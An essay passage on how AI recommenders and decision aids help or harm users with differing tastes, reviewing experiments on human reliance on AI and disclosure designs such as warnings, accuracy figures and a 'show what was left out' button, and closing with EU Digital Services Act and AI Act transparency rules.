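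Here too, the averages are consistent with harm to some users. By Kallus's formula, the best advice could have turned up to 18.4% of decisions from right to wrong. The sample was also selective, because about 35% of those who started the survey failed questions about the rules and could not continue, whereas people can use a shopping assistant without passing a test. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 later answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly. The benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly, while the results for the others were too noisy to show much.

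### A simulation of travel recommendations

Uğurel and Yabe studied recommendations for 250 simulated travellers with different tastes, who chose where to go after work in an artificial city. The travellers also differed in income, personality and how they made decisions. The benefit of an outing was the enjoyment of the activity minus the cost of getting there. The recommender learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60, averaging over five runs.

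In a simulation, researchers can run the same day again without the recommender, so they can count who was harmed instead of bounding it.

| | Average benefit of an outing | Better off than alone | Worse off than alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | – | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 43.8% | 39.7% |
| Recommends only if a benefit is likely enough | 0.214 | 50.4% | 31.4% |
| Recommends only if expected regret is low | 0.242 | 51.8% | 31.3% |
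| Knows every traveller's tastes | 0.377 | 53.4% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender raised the average benefit slightly but harmed almost as many travellers as it helped. The average gain is uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between the five runs. Travellers who tried to maximise their own benefit did worse with the standard recommender than without it. The two cautious recommenders made only suggestions that passed their test, even if that meant making none. Both raised the average benefit for every style of decision-making.

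The paper's text overstates two of these results. It gives the reduction in harmed travellers as roughly 30%, but the table's figures show 21%. It also reports that the cautious recommenders closed about two thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and the one given everyone's tastes, but the table shows about half.

The harm figures describe one outing per traveller, and some of that harm was bad luck. Even the recommender given everyone's tastes left 27.8% of travellers worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic. A traveller harmed on day 60 may still have gained over the two months, so these figures don't show how many travellers would have been better off without a recommender.

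### Testing when tastes differ

In the photograph, wildfire and hiring studies, the researchers could score everyone by the same standard. The correct label for a photograph of a dog is the same for everyone, and all players in the wildfire study want to save the forest. These studies can show whether narrowing the options reduces mistakes, but not what happens to someone whose favourite the system leaves out because most people want something else.

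Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated how much consumers with different tastes gained from seeing personalised product rankings instead of the same bestseller order. The gains were substantial but uneven. The experiment compared two orderings, so it doesn't show how either group would have done with no ranking at all.

A designer can test for uplift without knowing each participant's favourite. Suppose a film service gives half of its participants a shortlist and the other half the full catalogue, then asks everyone to rate their chosen film a day after watching it. Comparing the two groups' average ratings within each type shows whether that type gained, provided that participants' earlier unaided choices sort them into types reasonably well. The conformal method does require knowing each person's favourite, because it has to check whether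 the list left it out. Participants could find their favourite of ten sushi dishes by trying them all, but nobody can know for certain which of thousands of films they would have liked best.

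## Telling users where the system errs differently from them

If a trial shows that the list {A, B} fails type C users, the designer can change the list or tell users about the problem. Telling users where a list fails also matters when it works well on average. A system whose mistakes differ from a user's can help her because she can correct some of the system's mistakes, but only if she notices them. When the system fails at something she finds easy, she may not be watching for the error, and may make a mistake she would have avoided alone.

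This happened to nurses in a study that its researchers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. An AI tool gave them a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, highlighted relevant data, did both or did neither. Compared with working without the tool, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means they were more concerned about patients who did not need emergency attention than about those who did.

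The tool did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily alone, so the nurses had the knowledge to correct it. But follow-up analyses suggest they couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong, and highlighting the data beside the prediction made no significant difference. These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't measure how much harm such a tool would do on an ordinary shift.

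### What a designer can disclose

A designer can tell users about three separate matters:

- **Whom the list is for.** A note such as "Chosen to suit most customers" lets a user with unusual tastes know that she may be an exception.
- **What the list may omit.** The designer can state that the system compared ten options and kept two, or name the options it dropped.
- **Where the system fails and people don't.** A map application might warn drivers that it has no data on street markets, which any local would know about.

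A warning about failures wouldn't help a type C user, because the system was correct to offer {A, B} and leave out an option that few people want. She needs to know that the designer chose the list for other people, or that it leaves out C. The nurses did need such a warning, because they all wanted the same result and the tool was sometimes wrong about how to get it.

### When a warning pays

Suppose users can leave the list {A, B} and search all ten options on their own. A type C user who does so raises her chance of getting her favourite from 0 to 0.25. If a warning leads all type C users, and nobody else, to leave, total welfare rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

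The warning may also put off users whom the list serves well. A type A or type B user who leaves lowers her chance from 0.75 to 0.25. If a fraction q of these users leaves, total welfare is

0.65 − 0.4q

so the warning pays only while q is below one in eight. If only a fraction r of type C users leaves, the change in total welfare is 0.05r − 0.4q. A type C user then has to be more than eight times as likely to leave as anyone else.

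A vague warning is unlikely to achieve this. If it makes every user equally likely to leave, it always lowers total welfare, because the majority loses more than the minority gains. The limit is even stricter for small groups. If type C made up 1% of users, the warning would no longer raise total welfare once about one in 200 of the other users left.

Warnings are more worthwhile when users choose more accurately. If a user's favourite has a weight of 9 instead of 3, she gets it half the time when she chooses alone and 90% of the time when she chooses from a pair that contains it. Type C users then gain more by leaving and the others lose less, so the warning is worthwhile as long as fewer than 31% of the others leave.

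A designer who wants no type to lose would worry less about overreaction. If all type C users leave, no type does worse than it would by searching alone, however many users of the other types also leave. The warning still can't satisfy uplift, because a type C user who searches alone does no better than she would without the system.

### How people predict a system's errors

Users already have expectations about where a system will fail, so warnings are most useful where those expectations are wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people form such expectations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision.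 A statistical model fitted to the responses predicted revisions more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

Vafa and colleagues give the example of a system that can answer every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve some of these problems may assume that it can do all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, she gets right answers two thirds of the time. A weaker system that can do only arithmetic might serve her better if she recognises its limits and uses it only for arithmetic, because its answers would then always be right. Telling her that the stronger system fails at single-variable calculus would let her use it safely for the other two kinds of question, instead of only for arithmetic.

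The researchers also scored eight models by how well people could predict their answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when users were willing to rely on answers they thought at least 50% likely to be right. It had the worst, 0.379, when they required 99%, but all eight scores were then between 0.379 and 0.392. The researchers estimated people's expectations and did not observe them using the models. The models are several generations old, so the ranking is out of date, but the method would work for current assistants.

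People form wrong expectations of an AI partly because they assume that what is difficult for them is also difficult for it. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though their estimates fell only about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's answers. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

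Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Half of the parents saw errors that a person might make. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy and gets advice on where to install it. The other half saw stranger errors, comparable to answering the car seat question with advice about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the strange errors put off some parents whom it could have helped. A designer who illustrates a warning with a bizarre failure may similarly increase q.

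A newer experiment found less aversion to strange errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 adults in the United States a generative AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a survey, however, participants' general expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams.

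Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept unfamiliar errors if they can see the pattern. People aren't confused, for example, that a calculator is far better than they are at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. The parents may also have reacted more strongly because the tool's errors followed a simple pattern of difficulty, while a parent would struggle to guess why a chatbot had confused car seats with baby food. If so, designers can make strange errors less off-putting by describing when they occur.

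### General warnings and accuracy figures

The simplest disclosure is a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes" below every answer. It is easy to write, but it gives a type C user no more reason to leave than it gives a type A user, and a nurse can't tell from it which predictions to check.

An accuracy figure gives users more information, but they may not react to it strongly enough. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid. Someone who expected the same success rate on the new diagrams and didn't mind risk would have bid $0.45 after seeing one error in ten, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, a drop of only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, which was a good reason to bid less but doesn't obviously explain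 why the number of errors affected their bids so little.

Accuracy figures are more useful when people choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could delegate decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to any of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Without any information, they delegated too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. When they could see each system's accuracy, they usually avoided the poor ones, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The number of decisions they delegated stayed about the same.

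In one condition with many poor systems, participants could also see how good each system's data was. They avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Even with full information, they were reluctant to use good systems, which Erlei and colleagues think may reflect risk aversion.

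An average can also mislead people whose tastes differ. The list {A, B} contains the favourite of 80% of users, so a designer could truthfully advertise that figure. But the rate is 100% for users of types A and B and 0% for users of type C, so 80% is wrong for every individual. A figure for each type would be more informative, though users would have to know their own type to use it.

### Describing the cases in which the system fails

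A more specific warning tells users which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people. Each participant classified 30 items of one type, either hotel reviews (as genuine or fake), satellite images or photographs of birds. One group worked alone and a second saw an AI's answers. A third saw the answers and, on items of a kind the AI often got wrong, a note with a warning such as that the AI was only 20% accurate on those items.

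The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. On the reviews, participants who saw the notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they were about 8 points more accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly on the satellite images, which people classified correctly about 90% of the time without help. The notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with seeing the AI's answers alone, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the notes caused the gains.

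The clearest evidence for the notes comes from people telling apart two species of woodpecker. They did well when working alone, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and did well again when a note warned them. The nurses had the same problem, and a similar note might have helped them.

On the reviews, the notes didn't improve accuracy in either difficult group. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew that the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A designer can't assume that users will work this out, and should tell them what to do as well as what the AI gets wrong.

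Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be short, suggest an action and cover only common or serious failures. Developers who know about a failure could also try to fix it, but they often find that fixing one failure causes another. Until they succeed, a description lets people use the system despite the failure.

### Showing what information the system lacks

Designers often don't know in advance where a system will fail, but they know what data it uses. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports experiments in which people forecast product demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight whether or not they had extra information. This raised their forecasting error by 20% to 61%.

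Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and a shop manager knows about a promotion that will add 40. If she averages her forecast of 140 with the algorithm's, she gets 120, which is too low. For another product, the algorithm correctly predicts 100, while she guesses 130 without any extra information. Averaging gives her 115, which is too high. She should start from the algorithm's figure in both cases and change it only for the promotion.

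When the researchers showed participants which information the algorithm used, the error fell by 25%. In another experiment, they steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting only for information that the participants alone had, which reduced the error by 34%. A shopping assistant could list what it used to recommend shoes, such as price, size and reviews. A user with wide feet would then know to check the width. This helps with differences in taste as well as mistakes, because the user can see when the assistant has no data on something she cares about.

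Such a list may also stop users from counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who combine an AI's recommendation with their own information imperfectly, for example through correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent. If a shopper has already read the reviews that an assistant relies on, its agreement with her should add little to her confidence.

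### Notes on a single item

A system can also show how confident it is about each case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested AI predictions in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left uncertain cases to people, who could see its prediction. But seeing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. A designer who mainly wants people to think harder about uncertain cases may therefore gain more from pointing out those cases than from showing the AI's answers.

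For a shortlist, the designer could warn only users whose tastes the system is unsure about. Suppose the system has the clue from the earlier example, which points to the right user type 60% of the time, and the designer warns only the 28% of users for whom it points to C. The warning then does more good than harm as long as fewer than 37.5% of the type A and type B users who see it leave, which is three times the limit for a warning to everyone. A designer with this clue could instead put C on those users' lists, but a targeted warning also works when the system can tell that a user is unusual without knowing what she wants.

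### Practice with feedback

People can also learn a system's weaknesses by using it. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should solve a problem, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The person succeeded 78% of the time on problems that were easy for people and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. So the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

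For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Only 55% of them found the best policy, and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it everything. Making an assistant seem less human may therefore improve users' expectations even without a warning, although this was a small experiment.

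Descriptions can help users more as they practice. In the hotel review task in the study by Cabrera and colleagues, participants who saw the notes started at about the same level as those who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item.

Experience without clear feedback can mislead. AI Frontiers also cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A shopper gets even less feedback, because she rarely learns how much she would have liked a product she didn't buy. Practice is most useful for professionals who handle many similar cases and can find out the right answers.

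### A button that shows what the system left out

Users who see a warning know that something may be missing, but they still have to find it. A "show what was left out" button can make this easier, depending on what it reveals. If it shows all ten options, a type C user has to choose without help again. If it adds only the next most popular option, C, she gets her favourite 60% of the time.

| What the designer adds to {A, B} | Who acts on it | Types A and B | Type C | Total welfare |
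|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A warning that leads users to search alone | Type C only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| A warning that leads users to search alone | Everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A button that adds C | Type C only | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A button that adds C | Everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Overreaction does much less damage with the button, because a type A or type B user who presses it loses only 0.15. In this example, the button does not lower total welfare as long as type C users are at least as likely to press it as everyone else. It also satisfies uplift if more than 42% of type C users press it.

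It is unclear whether users would press the button. A type C user who wants C and can't see it has a reason to look further, but one who mistakes A for her favourite doesn't. The button's label could help by naming the option it adds ("Also popular: C") instead of offering "more results". The button also works only if the system can identify the right option to add. If the next option on its list were one that nobody wants, pressing the button would only make mistakes more likely.

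### The case for saying less

One argument against warning users is that warnings make them distrust a system that would help them, but the evidence is mixed. The strange errors put some parents off a useful chatbot, while the notes in the study by Cabrera and colleagues had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. That study had only about 25 people in each group for each task, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Erlei and colleagues' participants delegated about as often with accuracy scores as without them.

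Users may also ignore or misunderstand what they read. People who see too many alerts start to dismiss them, so Cabrera and colleagues suggest limiting descriptions to important failures. In the hiring experiment, many participants later gave wrong answers to questions about their algorithm. Most people gain little from information they forget, though it may still help the few who need it.

A warning can also go out of date. Suppose an app identifies woodpeckers correctly 20% of the time and birdwatchers do so 80% of the time, so the designer adds a note advising them to rely on their own judgement. If an update raises the app's accuracy to 95%, anyone who still follows the note will be 15 percentage points less accurate than the app. The update may also cause new failures that the note doesn't cover. The designer should retest the system after each update and remove warnings that no longer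 apply, which is easier if there are few of them.

These objections apply most strongly to long or vague warnings that interrupt everyone, and less to a short note shown in the cases it concerns or a button that users can ignore.

### Hiding a deliberate mismatch

A type C user loses from {A, B} so that others can gain. If the designer doesn't tell her this, she can't easily avoid the loss by looking elsewhere. The button largely removes one possible objection to warning her, that a warning would harm the other users more than it would help her.

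A mismatch that benefits the user herself is harder to judge. In the route example, leaving out Alice's second-best route raises her chance of choosing correctly from 90% to 100%. The designer could argue that Alice wants the best route more than she wants an explanation, and that explaining the omission might undo its benefit.

However, the designer can explain the rule without showing the route. They could tell Alice that the application hides routes that are easy to confuse with the best one, and let her reveal them. If she reveals them on half of her trips, she chooses correctly 95% of the time. Even if she always reveals them, she does as well as she would alone, so the most she can lose from disclosure is the benefit of the mismatch.

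Disclosure also protects Alice if the system is wrong about her favourite, because leaving out the runner-up can then make her worse off than if she had chosen alone. She may know that her tastes have changed, or that the system has confused her with someone else in her household. She can act on this only if she knows the system leaves out options she might like.

Undisclosed omissions also create a problem of trust. A shop might leave out a cheaper product because customers confuse it with a better one, or because the shop earns less from it, and customers would see the same list in both cases. If designers could keep well-meant omissions secret, self-serving ones would be easier to hide.

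Song and colleagues suggest that people might sometimes benefit from choosing less personalisation, for example by deleting stored information or picking a tool that matches their beliefs less closely. To make that choice, people need some idea of how well a tool matches them. A designer who hides a mismatch makes it harder for them to judge whether they want more or less personalisation.

Following Rawls, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose in *Nudge* that governments avoid any policy they would be unwilling to defend in public. By this standard, a designer may leave out Alice's second-best route but must be willing to tell her why. A setting she can turn on or off, such as "Hide routes I might confuse with the best one", would meet this standard without an explanation on every trip. It would also let her consent in advance.

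The list's label matters too. If the application showed Alice her best and worst routes, "Your top two routes" would be false, but "Your best route and one alternative" would be true. Even someone who thinks designers have no duty to explain every omission can object to a false label.

### What European Union law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which suggest or rank information for users. The explanation must appear in the terms and conditions, in plain language, and include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several ways of ordering the results, the platform must let them switch between them easily from the part of the interface where the results appear.

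These duties have applied to the first very large platforms since August 2023 and to other platforms since 17 February 2024, though most small companies are exempt. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. This includes marketplaces and social networks, so the duties probably cover a shopping assistant built into a marketplace. They may not cover an assistant that only writes private answers.

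A platform could comply with Article 27 by stating that it ranks products mainly by popularity. A type C user who read the terms and conditions would learn that the list may not suit her. The article doesn't require the platform to tell her which options it left out, how often it makes mistakes or which users it serves badly.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a description of failures. Providers of high-risk AI systems must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and what known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

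However, these instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a hospital, and Article 13 doesn't require that organisation to pass them on to job applicants or patients. Many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices are high-risk, but ordinary assistants for shopping, driving routes or email drafts generally aren't.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

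Erlei and colleagues argue that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than detailed reporting, since their participants benefited from a single accuracy score. They also warn that companies have an incentive to publish favourable results and hide unfavourable ones, which is a reason not to leave disclosure entirely to companies. But a single score wouldn't help type C users. To protect them, a rule would have to require separate results for different groups of users. Article 13 requires this only for high-risk systems, and Article 27 doesn't require it at all.
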